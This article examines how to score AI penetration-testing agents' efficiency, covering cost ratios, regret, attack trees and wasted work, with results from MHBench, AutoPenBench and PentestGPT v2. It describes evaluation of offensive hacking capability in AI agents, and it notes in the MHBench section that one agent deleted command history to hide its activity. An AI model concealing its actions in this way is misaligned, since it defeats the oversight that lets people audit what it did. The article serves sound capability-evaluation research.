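This takes very little time even on large networks, but AND conditions make the calculation harder. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) explains this for attack trees, which are diagrams that break an attacker's goal into smaller steps with AND and OR conditions. A simple method takes the cheapest option at each OR and adds the costs at each AND. It is fast and correct if no step appears in more than one branch, but it can be wrong when branches share a step.

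The simple method can overestimate the minimum cost of reaching the payroll server, which requires both a foothold in the finance office and a password. Suppose that taking over the manager's laptop costs 4 and provides both. Taking over another machine in the office costs 3, and finding the password in the unprotected file also costs 3. The simple method picks the lower-cost option for each requirement and gets 3 + 3 = 6. It misses the true minimum of 4 because it counts the laptop's cost once for the foothold and again for the password. An agent that took over the laptop would get a cost ratio of 6/4 (1.5), and an agent that used the other machine and the file would get 1 instead of 4/6 (0.67).

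Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved that finding the smallest successful attack is NP-hard when branches can share steps, so no known method stays fast on every such graph as the graphs get larger. Many individual graphs are still manageable. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give an exact algorithm that converts the tree into a form that is usually compact but can become exponentially large. *MaxSAT Evaluation 2019* (2019) treats the least-effort attack as a problem for MaxSAT solvers, programs that look for the way to satisfy a set of logical conditions with the lowest total weight.

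If the program searching for the cheapest route runs out of time, the evaluator may have only upper and lower bounds on the lowest cost. Suppose the program has found a route with a cost of 5 and proved that no route costs less than 4. If the agent completed a route with a cost of 8, its route ratio is between 4/8 (0.5) and 5/8 (0.63). The evaluator should publish that range.

The simple method still works for some definitions of cost, such as the difficulty of a route's hardest step, because counting a shared step twice doesn't change that difficulty. For the payroll server, it correctly picks the other machine and the file, because neither has a difficulty above 3.

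Steps can also fail. If a failed attempt changes nothing and the agent can keep trying, the evaluator can divide the cost of each attempt by its chance of success. An attempt that costs 2 and works half the time then costs 4 on average, and Dijkstra's algorithm still applies. But if a failure can close off a step for good, the best plan has to include what to do after each failure. *Enhancing Network Resilience through Machine Learning-powered Graph Combinatorial Optimization* (2023) includes a proof that finding an attacker's best policy is #P-hard when edges can fail, which makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) proves a form of NP-hardness for networks that mix AND and OR conditions, even when the attacker can try each step in an AND condition at most twice.

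### Ratios above 1

An edge missing from the reference graph can push a cost ratio above 1, but a detour can bring the whole-run ratio back below 1 and hide the gap. If the graph lacks the step from the mail server to the admin workstation, an agent that makes a detour to the print server and then uses the missing step has a route ratio of 7/5 (1.4) but a whole-run ratio of 7/8 (0.88). SPL would hide the missing edge even without the detour, because it caps each score at 1.

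Evaluators should therefore calculate the uncapped route ratio first and investigate anything above 1.

### Averaging repeated runs

Some evaluators outside security average only the successful runs. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) does this for agents that use websites, dividing the number of steps an agent took by the number in a reference solution. Three of the agents took nearly twice as many steps on failed tasks as on successful ones, so the average leaves out much of their least efficient work. *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, uses a similar average.

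SPL counts failures but ignores their cost. If an agent attempts the example network ten times and succeeds five times at a cost of 12 each, its SPL is 0.21 whatever the failures cost. If each failure costs 2, the total cost is 70, or 14 per success. If each failure costs 20, the total is 160, or 32 per success. Cost per success is therefore a useful addition if the evaluator sets the limit on each run in advance. AutoPenBench stops an agent after 30 steps on its simpler tasks and 60 on its realistic ones, and raising those limits could increase the cost of failures.

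*GeoAgentBench* (2026) defines two ways to average the ratios for agents that analyse maps. An evaluator can take the mean of the ratios from each run, or divide the total minimum cost by the agent's total cost. Suppose one agent succeeds twice on the example network, where the minimum cost is 5, with routes that cost 5 and 25. A second agent also succeeds twice, at a cost of 10 each time. The mean of the ratios is 0.6 for the first agent and 0.5 for the second. Using totals, the first agent scores 10/30 (0.33) and the second 10/20 (0.5), so the ranking reverses.

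The mean of the ratios is better for judging how direct an agent's runs typically are, and the totals are better for judging the total edge weight of its routes. If the test covers several networks, the evaluator should average within each network before averaging across them. Otherwise, networks with more successful runs will count for more, and if the evaluator uses totals, networks whose routes have higher total edge weights will too.

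Averaging over only successful runs can also make an agent look better than it is if it only succeeds on easy networks. Evaluators should report the success rate and compare ratios only on networks that both agents solved. Anderson and colleagues also suggest publishing the distribution of the ratios, which would show that the erratic agent had one perfect run and one very poor one.

### Has anyone measured this on live machines?

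No published evaluation of AI agents on live machines appears to report either cost ratio. Ariadne compares its agents' paths with the shortest ones, but on synthetic graphs. He et al. list the main metric of each of the 19 benchmarks they reviewed. These metrics include success rates, partial credit and, in two benchmarks, comparisons with human competitors.

The closest precedent in security is a score for human trainees. *A Framework for the Evaluation of Trainee Performance in Cyber Range Exercises* (Andreolini, Colacino and colleagues, 2020) proposed turning each trainee's actions into a graph and comparing it with the instructor's. *Evaluating Trainees in Large Cyber Exercises* (Artioli, Andreolini and colleagues) defines one of the scores as the length of the shortest path in the instructor's graph divided by the length of the shortest path in the trainee's. Trainees who don't finish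 get 0. This route ratio counts steps, so the example run would get a perfect 2/2 despite its detour.

Artioli and colleagues also tested a score based on how closely the two graphs match. In one simulation with 50 machines, an expert reached the goal in one step and scored 0.035. A beginner took nine steps and never reached the goal, but scored higher, at 0.07, because the beginner's graph had more in common with the instructor's. The path-length score ranked them correctly, giving the expert 1 and the beginner 0. But these trainees were simulated and moved around the graphs at random, so the test doesn't show how well either score works on real activity.

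AutoPenBench has most of what an evaluator would need to calculate a whole-run ratio for AI agents. Its 33 tasks run on live, isolated systems, and each has between 3 and 19 "gold steps", the fewest commands in one possible solution. Gioacchini and colleagues use success and progress rates for their main results instead of comparing the agents' command counts with these minimums. In a separate test, GPT-4o solved one task, which has eight gold steps, in all five attempts. Dividing eight by the number of commands in each attempt would have shown how direct each success was. An agent could still score above 1 by finding a shorter solution or by combining several actions into one command.

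## Should an agent be judged by what it could have known?

A fair judgement of an agent's decisions depends on what it knew and what it could have found out with reasonable effort. Cost ratios leave out both, because they compare the agent's route with the hindsight-best route, the lowest-cost route for someone who already knows the whole graph. The agent has to discover the graph as it goes. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) explains that penetration testers find out a network's layout piece by piece and don't know how a machine is set up until they scan it. A low cost ratio can therefore come from a poor decision or from bad luck.

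The hindsight-best route is a fair standard if the agent starts with the whole graph and every step reliably succeeds, because the agent could then work out the route in advance. Ariadne comes close to this because its agents can query the entire graph. In MHBench, the instructions give the agent the goal and details such as the network's external addresses, and the agent has to discover the rest.

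### How a sound choice can get a bad score

Suppose an agent can reach its goal through either of two servers, X and Y. An attempt on X costs 4 and has an 80% chance of working. An attempt on Y costs 3 and has a 30% chance, independently of X. The agent knows these figures, and if its first attempt fails, it tries the other server.

Trying X first has an expected cost of 4 + (0.2 × 3) = 4.6, because the agent needs Y only when X fails. Trying Y first has an expected cost of 3 + (0.7 × 4) = 5.8. The agent should therefore try X first, but its whole-run ratio depends on which servers turn out to work:

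| What works | Chance | Cheapest route | X first: cost (ratio) | Y first: cost (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 24% | 3 | 4 (0.75) | 3 (1) |
| Only X | 56% | 4 | 4 (1) | 7 (0.57) |
| Only Y | 6% | 3 | 7 (0.43) | 3 (1) |
| Neither | 14% | none | 7 (failed) | 7 (failed) |

If only Y works, the agent that made the sound choice scores 3/7 (0.43) and the agent that made the unsound choice scores 1. The unsound choice gets the higher score whenever Y works, which is 30% of the time.

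The route ratio doesn't solve the problem. When only Y works, the agent that tried X first gets a perfect score, because its failed attempt on X isn't part of the completed route. But when both servers work, that agent still gets 3/4, even though its decision was correct.

### Two identical web servers

Singer and colleagues describe a run that was affected by this kind of luck. On MHBench's Equifax-inspired network, Incalmo entered the dead-end web server before the one that held a file of database login details.

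As far as the published description shows, the agent could not have known which server to try first. Both servers ran the same vulnerable version of the same software, and Singer and colleagues put the login file on one of them at random. The servers had different addresses, but the agent couldn't have used those to predict a random placement. An evaluator building a similar test should still scan both servers from outside, in case adding the file left a visible difference, such as an extra open port.

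Suppose taking over each web server has a weight of 2 in the attack graph, and getting from the login file to a database has a weight of 4. An agent that happens to pick the right server first has a total of 6 and gets a whole-run ratio of 1. An agent that picks the wrong one first has a total of 8 and gets 6/8 (0.75). The expected total is 7 whichever server the agent tries first, so neither choice is a mistake. Even a perfect agent would average only about 0.88 over many networks like this.

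### Measuring regret

One information-relative score is regret, the extra cost that the agent's choices add on average compared with the best strategy for someone with the same information. (Some fields measure regret against the best outcome in hindsight, which would bring the luck back in.)

Let h be everything the agent has learned so far. V(h) is the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal from that point, and Q(h, a) is the expected cost if the agent takes action a now and makes the best choices afterwards. The regret of choosing a is then:

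Regret(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h)

Trying Y first has a regret of 5.8 − 4.6 = 1.2. Trying X first has a regret of 0. If X fails, moving on to Y also has a regret of 0, because no better option remains. An agent that tries X first and then Y therefore has a total regret of 0, even if it ends up spending 7.

Regret still penalises waste that an agent could have avoided. In one run on a different MHBench network, Incalmo with Claude Haiku 3.5 took over all 15 external web servers twice, which added 35 minutes. By the second round, the agent had enough information to identify the repeated work as unnecessary.

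To calculate regret, an evaluator needs to know which actions were open to the agent, what each cost, how likely each was to work and what the agent had learned. The evaluator then has to find the best strategy, which is easy only in simple cases. *An Algorithm to Find Optimal Attack Paths in Nondeterministic Scenarios* (Sarraute, Richarte and Lucángeli Obes, 2013) proves that an attacker with several independent ways to reach a goal should divide the cost of each by its chance of success and try the one with the lowest result first. For the two servers, this gives 4/0.8 = 5 for X and 3/0.3 = 10 for Y.

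The rule also works for whole routes that share no steps. Suppose an agent knows the layout of the example network, and every step is certain to work except the last one, into the database. That step has a 30% chance of working from the admin workstation and an 80% chance from either the web server or the backup server.

| Route | Cost | Chance of working | Cost divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
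| Backup server | 7 | 80% | 8.75 |
| Web server | 8 | 80% | 10 |
| Mail server and admin workstation | 5 | 30% | 16.7 |

The best strategy tries the routes in the order shown, with an expected cost of 7 + (0.2 × 8) + (0.04 × 5) = 8.8. An agent that starts with the lowest-cost route, through the mail server, and then tries the backup and web servers has an expected cost of 11.0, so its regret is 2.2.

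Sorting actions this way is fast, and the researchers used it to plan attacks on networks of up to 1,000 machines. But it requires actions to succeed or fail independently of each other, and real failures often share a cause.

### When one failure predicts another

Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2012), in *POMDPs Make Better Hackers*, dealt with shared causes by modelling an intrusion as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the attacker can't see the true state of the network. The attacker starts with an initial belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates it after each scan or attack. Shmaryahu, Shani and colleagues (2017), in *Partially Observable Contingent Planning for Penetration Testing*, also argue that classical planning is a poor model of attacks because a real attacker has only partial information.

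In an example from the 2012 paper, an attacker can target either of two programs on the same machine, and both attacks fail if a certain protection is on. The attacker's reward is 100 for taking over the machine, minus 10 for each action. After a scan shows that the first program is present, the attack on the second has about a 20% chance of working, so its expected value is (0.2 × 100) − 10 = 10. If the attacker tries the first program and fails, the protection is probably on. The second attack's chance of working then falls to about 5%, and its expected value falls to (0.05 × 100) − 10 = −5, so the best strategy is to leave that machine alone. A grader who assumed the two attacks were independent might wrongly mark an agent down for giving up.

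The difficulty is how quickly the number of states grows with the size of the network. This one machine needs 19 states to describe which programs it has, whether they are vulnerable, whether the protection is on and whether the attacker is in control. A network of seven such machines would have 19⁷ combinations, or about 900 million.

Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann simplified the problem by solving each machine separately and combining the results. In tests on networks of one to six machines, small enough to solve the whole model as well, this shortcut lost an average of 1.96% of the attack's value and at most 14.1%. It took less than 37 seconds with about 100 machines and 100 possible attacks, but the loss at that size is unknown without a full solution to compare against. In the small tests, the average loss rose with the number of machines. Since the shortcut can miss the best strategy,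 a regret score based on it could be too low, or even negative for a very good agent.

The model also assumes the attacker knows the network's layout and which connections its firewalls allow. That is reasonable when a company is testing itself, but many AI agents have to discover the layout. Adding every possible layout to the model would make it much larger still.

### Can evaluators avoid probabilities?

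The competitive ratio requires no estimate of how likely each step is to work. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1991), in *Shortest paths without a map*, used it to judge strategies for crossing unfamiliar territory. They divided the distance a searcher covers by the shortest distance possible with a complete map, and looked for the strategy with the lowest worst-case ratio. *Tight asymptotic competitive ratio for the Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted grids* (2026) defines that shortest distance as what the traveller would have covered "knowing the blockages in advance". This is the same standard as the hindsight-best route, but the fraction is inverted, so 1 is best and higher numbers are worse.

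Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced the Canadian Traveller's Problem as an example. A traveller has a road map, but snow may have blocked some roads, and the traveller discovers a blockage only on reaching one end of the road. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis treated this as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather to make the ratio as high as possible. An evaluator using this approach needs to know which steps might fail, but not how often.

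Even the best strategy can have a high ratio. According to *The Covering Canadian Traveller Problem Revisited* (2023), if snow has blocked at most k roads, no strategy without random choices can guarantee a ratio below 2k + 1. For example, four roads of equal length might lead to the same town, with three of them blocked just before the end. An unlucky traveller would drive along all three and back before taking the fourth, covering seven times the shortest distance.

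Hoffmann (2015), in *Simulated Penetration Testing*, adapted this to network attacks as the "Canadian Hacker Problem", with two changes. An intruder must attempt a step to learn whether it works, but keeps every foothold and so never has to travel back. If four routes take equal effort and three fail at the last step, an intruder may need up to four times the minimum effort. An agent that scored 0.25 on such a network might therefore have made no mistakes.

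Finding the strategy with the best guarantee is also hard. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved that the traveller's problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and no fast general method is known. According to *The Canadian Traveller Problem* (1991), this result applies when there is no fixed limit on how many roads might be blocked. Minimising the traveller's average cost instead is #P-hard. *Route Planning under Uncertainty* gives fast exact methods for some special networks, including one-way networks without loops, but these methods are for travellers and would need adapting for intruders.

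For grading, the more serious problem is that a worst case can be very unlikely. In the two-server example, the worst ratio is 7/3 (2.33) for trying X first and 7/4 (1.75) for trying Y first. Trying Y first therefore gets the better competitive ratio because of a case that happens only 6% of the time, even though it is worse on average. If an agent has good evidence about which attack is likely to work, a score that doesn't account for this evidence will sometimes penalise the agent for using it. The competitive ratio makes more sense when nobody can put even rough probabilities on the steps.

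### Who chooses the probabilities?

Any score based on expected cost needs an initial belief that someone has to choose. Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann started from the results of the last penetration test and used a simple model of how often people update their software. They called this model reasonable but not realistic. Hoffmann later wrote that the question of how to obtain the initial belief was "still wide open", and that this belief should ideally reflect what different kinds of real hackers know.

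Evaluators who generate their own networks have an advantage because they know the probabilities they used. In the Equifax-inspired network, for example, each web server had a 50% chance of holding the login file. But the agent may not know these probabilities. If a generator hid useful passwords on print servers 80% of the time, an agent that expected to find them on mail servers would have high regret for what might be a sensible guess about a real network. The evaluator could tell every agent how the generator works, or base the generator's probabilities on real networks.

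Evaluators can often tell which choice was better without knowing the exact probabilities. If Y has a 30% chance of working, trying X first is the right choice as long as X has more than a 40% chance, so an evaluator who thinks X's chance is between 60% and 90% can be confident that X was the better first choice. The size of the regret is less certain, since it is 1.2 if X has an 80% chance but only 0.6 if X has a 60% chance. Evaluators should therefore calculate regret for a range of plausible probabilities and publish how much it changes.

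### What if the agent didn't look?

Judging an agent only by what it knew excuses one that knew little because it never investigated. Singer and colleagues found that in many runs, the model could have queried Incalmo's attack graph service to check for more paths to explore, but didn't. Incalmo also failed on three networks that required scans from both outside and inside. The model didn't seem to take into account that scanning from a different place could give different results.

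The solution is to treat gathering information as an action with its own cost, as a POMDP does. Suppose that, in a variant of the two-web-server network, a scan shows which server holds the login file. Without the scan, the expected cost of getting the file is 2 + (0.5 × 2) = 3. If the scan costs 0.5, scanning and then entering the right server costs 2.5, so skipping the scan has a regret of 0.5. If the scan costs 1.5, the total is 3.5 and the agent is right to skip it.

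This also penalises agents that scan more than they need to. Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann criticised an approach that scanned everything before planning an attack, because the scans took time and created a lot of network traffic. In their model, the attacker checks for a program only if it intends to attack that program.

### Cheaper ways to allow for luck

Evaluators can run each agent on many randomised variants of a network, which removes much of the luck without requiring them to calculate the best strategy. Suppose the evaluator in the two-server example keeps only variants where at least one server works. An agent that always tries X first then averages a whole-run ratio of 0.89, and one that always tries Y first averages 0.72, so the hindsight score now ranks them correctly. With 20 variants, the expected difference is about twice its standard error, so a small test could still get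 the order wrong.

To average out luck, the evaluator needs to move the login file between runs while keeping the rest of the network the same. If the file is always on the second web server, an agent that always starts with the first will be unlucky every time. Even when the file moves, a perfect agent may average less than 1, so the results are better for comparing agents than for judging how close each came to perfect play.

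Human baselines give a standard that people can reach. Evaluators can give security experts the same network and starting information as the agent, then compare average costs. The experts don't know the hidden graph either, so their results already reflect how hard the way in was to find. However, experts make mistakes, so matching them doesn't show that an agent chose well. Small groups can also do well by luck. If five people each choose between the two web servers at random, there is a 19% chance that at least four pick the right one first. Testing the experts on several variants would reduce the effect of luck here too.

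The most informative substitute is probably to score each choice from the agent's log. During each MHBench run, Singer and colleagues recorded the model's conversations, the tasks it carried out and the states it reached in the attack graph. Incalmo also keeps a database of what its scans and attacks have revealed, which its attack graph service uses to find possible paths. An evaluator with similar records, saved at each decision, could reconstruct what the agent knew, list its options and estimate the cost of each. If experts or an LLM judge make the estimates, they should see the log only up to that decision, so that the outcome doesn't influence them.

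In the example run, the agent left the print server and went through the web server at a cost of 8, although it could have reached the database through the admin workstation at a cost of 4. If the log shows that the agent had already found the workstation and its route to the database, the choice has a regret of 4. If the agent scanned from the mail server and did not find the workstation, going through the web server may have been its best option. If it never scanned there, the evaluator should penalise it for skipping the scan, provided the scan was worth its cost.

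The log can't show everything the agent knew, because the model also has knowledge from its training. Singer and colleagues point out that information in the log can also get lost among thousands of lines of output. If an agent received a useful password and overlooked it, that should still count against it, since keeping track of what it has found is part of the skill being tested.

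## How much of an agent's work was wasted?

Work is wasted if the agent could have avoided it with what it knew at the time. Off-route work is easier to measure but includes more than waste, because an agent that starts without a map has to explore, and some of that exploring will lead nowhere.

### One run, three percentages

In the example run, 4 of the agent's 12 units of work (33%) were off-route. But one off-route step, from the starting machine to the mail server (S-M), also begins the route to the database that takes the least work. An evaluator who counts only the steps outside every route would count just the move to the print server (M-P), which took 3 units, or 25% of the run's work.

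| What the evaluator counts | Cost | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Steps outside the completed route | 4 | 33% |
| Steps outside every route | 3 | 25% |
| Everything above the cheapest route's cost | 7 | 58% |

The 58% is 1 minus the whole-run ratio of 0.42, so it also includes the extra 3 that the completed route cost.

Counting only steps outside every route is a poor measure of wasted work on large networks. In the six-layer network with 60 machines, each of the 520 edges belongs to some route. An agent that took over all 60 machines before entering the goal would use 61 edges, but a route needs only seven. If every edge counts equally, 54/61 (89%) of the agent's work is off the route it used to reach the goal, yet the count of steps outside every route is zero.

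### Sorting off-route work

None of these percentages allows for what the agent knew. To do that, an evaluator can sort the off-route commands into four kinds. Suppose the example run took 40 commands:

| Kind of work | Example | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| Completed route | taking over the web server, then the database | 12 |
| Necessary discovery | scanning to find out which machines exist | 12 |
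| Reasonable attempts that failed | trying a recovered password on the backup server, which rejects it | 8 |
| Repetition | running the same scan again from the same place | 5 |
| Irrelevant actions | deleting the command history on the intruder's own computer | 3 |

Of the agent's 40 commands, 28 (70%) were off-route, but only eight (20%) were repeated or irrelevant. The 20% is a better estimate of how much work the agent could have avoided.

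Sorting the commands takes judgement. Repeating a command can be sensible if an exploit works only occasionally, or if something has changed, such as the agent gaining a new foothold from which a scan might reveal more machines. *MazeRunner* describes trial and error as inevitable when an agent can't see inside its target, and gives the example of trying one attack with many settings. An evaluator should count a command as repetition only if the earlier result was clear and nothing relevant has changed since.

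The move to the print server was a reasonable attempt if the agent had reason to expect useful passwords there, but irrelevant if an earlier scan had shown that the server held nothing useful and offered no route onward.

Agents can also waste effort on the route they complete. *Environment-Grounded Multi-Agent Workflow for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2026) found that language models sometimes wrote scan commands with too many options, which made the scans slower. Such a scan might still find the machine the agent needs, so the lost time wouldn't count as off-route work. An evaluator could measure this delay by comparing how long different agents take to cross the same edge.

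### What MHBench's figures measure

The most detailed published figures on irrelevant work come from the MHBench study, which has used more than one definition. *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks* (Singer, Jain and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the Incalmo paper, described irrelevant commands as ones that can't reach any state in the attack graph. The later version defines a relevant task as one that a successful attack requires. The move to the print server is therefore relevant under the early definition, because the print server is a node in the graph, but irrelevant under the later one.

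To count wasted tasks, Singer and colleagues tagged any task whose command name and machine were missing from the reference solution, subject to a manual check. They applied this rule to ExpertPromptShell, the best of the existing systems they tested, in which a language model writes its own shell commands. They covered only the two networks where it had performed best, so the results could be worse elsewhere. One was the Equifax-inspired network, and the other was a chain of 25 machines, each holding login details for one other machine.

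Depending on the model and network, 47% to 90% of all the tasks ExpertPromptShell attempted were irrelevant. The main text gives this as a share of "commands", but the figure's caption and the description of the method refer to tasks.

The study also reports that ExpertPromptShell implemented 6% to 41% of tasks incorrectly, for example by scanning with the wrong settings. The main text gives this as a share of relevant tasks, but the caption seems to give it as a share of all tasks. The main text is probably right, because the researchers checked implementation only for tasks they hadn't tagged as irrelevant. If, for example, 60% of a system's tasks are irrelevant and its error rate is 30%, the system gets 28% of all its tasks right by the main text's definition, but only 10% by the caption's.

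Some of the tasks that Singer and colleagues call irrelevant, such as guessing passwords and looking for misconfigured files, could have been reasonable attempts, since they might work on an unfamiliar network. Other actions had no plausible use. For example, PentestGPT, another system they tested, often tried to hide its activity by deleting the command history on the attacker's own machine.

The tagging rule also misses repeated work. When Incalmo with Claude Haiku 3.5 took over the same 15 web servers twice, the second round wasted 35 of the 75 minutes allowed. The rule would presumably have tagged both rounds as relevant, because each server held login details for a different database and taking over the servers is part of the solution.

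These models are old by current standards. Haiku 3.5 dates from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4, which gave ExpertPromptShell its best results, dates from May 2025. In one run with Sonnet 4, ExpertPromptShell tried to write an exploit for a known flaw in web server software and got it wrong. botwerks' *claude's getting better at evil* (2026), a short blog post, quotes an Anthropic report that Sonnet 4.5 recognised a publicly known flaw at once and wrote code to exploit it without looking up the flaw or revising the code.

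More recent models also get further through long attacks. On The Last Ones, a 32-step range, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. AISI plots steps completed against tokens used, which shows how far each model gets with the same number of tokens. The plot doesn't show what the models did with the tokens that brought no progress, and nobody appears to have published an irrelevance count like MHBench's for these models.

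### Why agents stay on weak branches

An agent can also waste work by sticking with an approach that has stopped making progress. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues argue that this was a general weakness of earlier systems. They surveyed 28 systems, of which 10 met their criteria, and ran five on web-security challenges, single practice machines and GOAD. Two researchers then sorted 200 failed runs into two types:

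- Type A failures (42%) come from gaps in capability. The agent chooses a sound approach but lacks the right tool or gets the command wrong.
- Type B failures (58%) come from poor planning. The agent has the tools and knowledge it needs, but it forgets what it found, commits to one approach too early, keeps scouting without attacking, or can't join its steps into a complete attack.

Better tools help with Type A failures. When the researchers gave PentestGPT instructions for tools it had been missing, its success rate on the web challenges rose from 27% to 38%. Planning matters more in long attacks. On GOAD, where a successful attack takes five to ten steps, 79% of the failures were Type B.

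Deng and colleagues trace the planning failures to a single cause, which is that agents can't tell how difficult a branch is while they are working on it. An agent that doesn't know whether a path needs three steps or 30 may continue long after it should have given up. They built a new system, PentestGPT v2, that calculates a difficulty score for each branch:

Difficulty = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

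H is the estimated number of steps remaining, scaled so that the shortest open branch gets 0 and the longest gets 1. E is the strength of the evidence that the branch will work, C is how much of the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) is full, and S is the success rate on that branch so far. The system drops a branch if its difficulty stays above 0.8 after three attempts.

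Suppose the longest branch has weak evidence (0.3) and a low success rate (0.2), and the context window is 70% full. The branch's difficulty is 0.3 + 0.21 + 0.14 + 0.16 = 0.81, so the system drops it. If the window were only 60% full, the difficulty would be 0.79 and the system would keep pursuing it. So the decision can depend on how much text the agent has accumulated as well as on the network.

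Adding difficulty estimates reduced Type B failures from 58% to 27% (presumably both shares of the original number of failures) and left Type A failures unchanged. This supports the researchers' diagnosis, but the models may still have had some sense of difficulty. In a pilot study, GPT-4o ranked the branches fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, although its estimates of the remaining steps were off by 4.2 on average. The older systems may have failed partly because they weren't designed to have the model compare branches by difficulty.

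The researchers also measured how the new system explored 13 practice machines compared with the original PentestGPT:

| Average per machine | PentestGPT | PentestGPT v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Branches explored | 3.2 | 7.8 |
| Backtrack rate | 8% | 34% |
| Steps into a branch before changing course | 12.4 | 5.1 |
| Successful changes of course | 0.4 | 2.6 |

On one machine, PentestGPT tried 47 times to crack a stolen password record and never tried another approach. PentestGPT v2 also failed to crack it, but then found a flaw in the login page that let it in without the password.

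*Hackers or Hallucinators?* lists branches explored and backtrack rate among the measures that researchers use to profile how agents make decisions. Both measures are hard to compare between systems, because each system keeps its own record of what it has tried and may divide the same work into different branches. A reference graph would define the same branches for every agent. In the example run, the agent tried two of the three branches that leave the starting machine and changed course once, after two steps.

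Difficulty estimates may not have solved the problem. *MazeRunner*, which presents a competing system, still found a "depth-first trap" in PentestGPT v2 and in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Repeated failures on one task fill the model's context with details of that task, and the agent then loses track of its goal and creates redundant tasks.

### Does a record of past work prevent repetition?

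Earlier agents often repeated themselves. *From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025) found agents issuing commands they had already completed, mostly in systems whose parts didn't share information. A record of past work seems like an obvious remedy, and Lovelace and colleagues tested one on two agents.

The newer agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in two roles, a supervisor that chose each task and an executor that carried it out. The supervisor normally saw only the most recent tasks and observations, and any earlier ones that the current work depended on. In the test condition, a program copied every observation into notes that the supervisor could consult before ordering more exploration.

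| Machine | Runs without / with notes | Average decisions without / with | Average cost without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metasploitable 2 | 3 / 2 | 3.0 / 3.0 | $0.82 / $0.79 |
| Bob | 3 / 3 | 9.3 / 9.0 | $5.99 / $5.98 |
| Tr0ll | 3 / 3 | 9.0 / 6.3 | $3.60 / $3.04 |

All 17 runs succeeded, so the notes couldn't improve the success rate. They couldn't reduce repetition either, because the agent never repeated a task with the same objective, even without them. By a looser measure, which counted every return to something it had already examined, the agent went back at most four times per run, each time after new evidence. The notes therefore can't have reduced the number of decisions on Tr0ll by preventing repetition, and with three runs in each condition, the difference could easily be chance.

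The older agent ran Kimi K2.5 and wrote its own notes, which took an extra call to the model in every reasoning cycle. It solved Metasploitable 2 in an average of 2.4 cycles with or without notes, but the notes nearly tripled its reasoning time per cycle, from 99 to 287 seconds. Lovelace and colleagues don't report how the notes affected repetition in these runs.

The older agent repeated itself on Tr0ll. In one run, it re-examined a login service and reanalysed a recording of network traffic as though it had never seen either. But the researchers tested its notes only on Metasploitable 2, so we don't know whether notes would have helped on Tr0ll.

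Notes can also lead to wasted work. In an early version of the newer system, the executor could read the notes too. On one task, it spent so many turns looking things up that it ran out of turns one step short of full control.

Lovelace and colleagues also ran a newer model, Claude Opus 5, three times on a longer target called Enigma, without notes. The model never gained a foothold. Each run had 56 to 59 tasks, nearly all of them exploring or testing, and two of the three final records contained no exploitation attempts. The agent never repeated an objective, but it returned to the same two parts of the target 20 to 25 times per run, each time to investigate something slightly different.

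These tasks are hard to assign to one of the four kinds of off-route work. Each followed new evidence, so none was strict repetition, and each could have passed for necessary discovery on its own. An evaluator would have to judge whether one more question was worth pursuing after so many others had produced nothing useful.

### Why the lowest waste is not the best target

Waste matters because agents have limited time and money. *RangeFactory* gave each agent an hour and 300 turns to complete an attack, and success rates were about 10 percentage points lower in ranges with the most extra machines than in ranges with none. Agents probably used some of their limited time and turns on machines that didn't help them. But an agent can also waste less by giving up early.

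In the earlier network with two identical web servers, taking over each server has a weight of 2 and using the login file has a weight of 4. One agent stops if the first server has nothing useful, while another goes on to the second. Each agent has a 50% chance of picking the right server first.

| | Stops after one server | Tries both servers |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 100% |
| Average off-route share in successful runs | 0% | 12.5% |
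| Cost per success | 8 | 7 |

The agent that stops early has a perfect waste score whenever it succeeds, because it succeeds only when it is lucky. It also fails half the time and costs more per success. Adding failed runs to the waste score doesn't easily fix this, because a failed run has no completed route and all of its work would count as off-route. It is more useful to sort the work in failed runs into the four kinds and report it separately.

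Something similar happens in real tests. When Singer and colleagues ran PentestGPT on MHBench, it never executed more than six commands before giving up. In the RangeFactory tests, GPT-5.6-Luna made a median of 86 tool calls, far fewer than the other models did. It completed only 23.5% of the attacks, even though the researchers had told it which services were vulnerable. *RangeFactory* links the lower success rate to stopping earlier and exploring less on difficult attacks.

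Deng and colleagues measured this trade-off directly when they chose the settings for PentestGPT v2. They varied how readily it dropped a branch and tested each setting on 30 records of earlier attacks:

| Difficulty limit | Minimum attempts | Average wasted attempts | Branches wrongly dropped | Subtasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 2.1 | 8.4% | 71.2% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3.4 | 5.2% | 72.4% |
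| 0.8 | 3 | 4.1 | 2.8% | 73.8% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 5.8 | 1.9% | 73.2% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 6.9 | 1.2% | 72.1% |

The setting with the fewest wasted attempts completed the fewest subtasks, because it abandoned more branches that would have worked. The differences in completion are small for 30 records, so the exact best setting is uncertain. The researchers found the same pattern when they changed how strongly the system avoided difficult branches. Completion rose from 68.4% to 73.8% of subtasks as the backtrack rate rose from 12% to 34%, then fell to 69.8% at a backtrack rate of 51%.

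PentestGPT v2 quit too early on one of the 13 practice machines, which used an unusual communication protocol with no public documentation. It correctly identified the service but dropped the branch after three failed attempts. This kept its wasted work low, but the machine could only be solved by exploiting that protocol, so the agent never got in.

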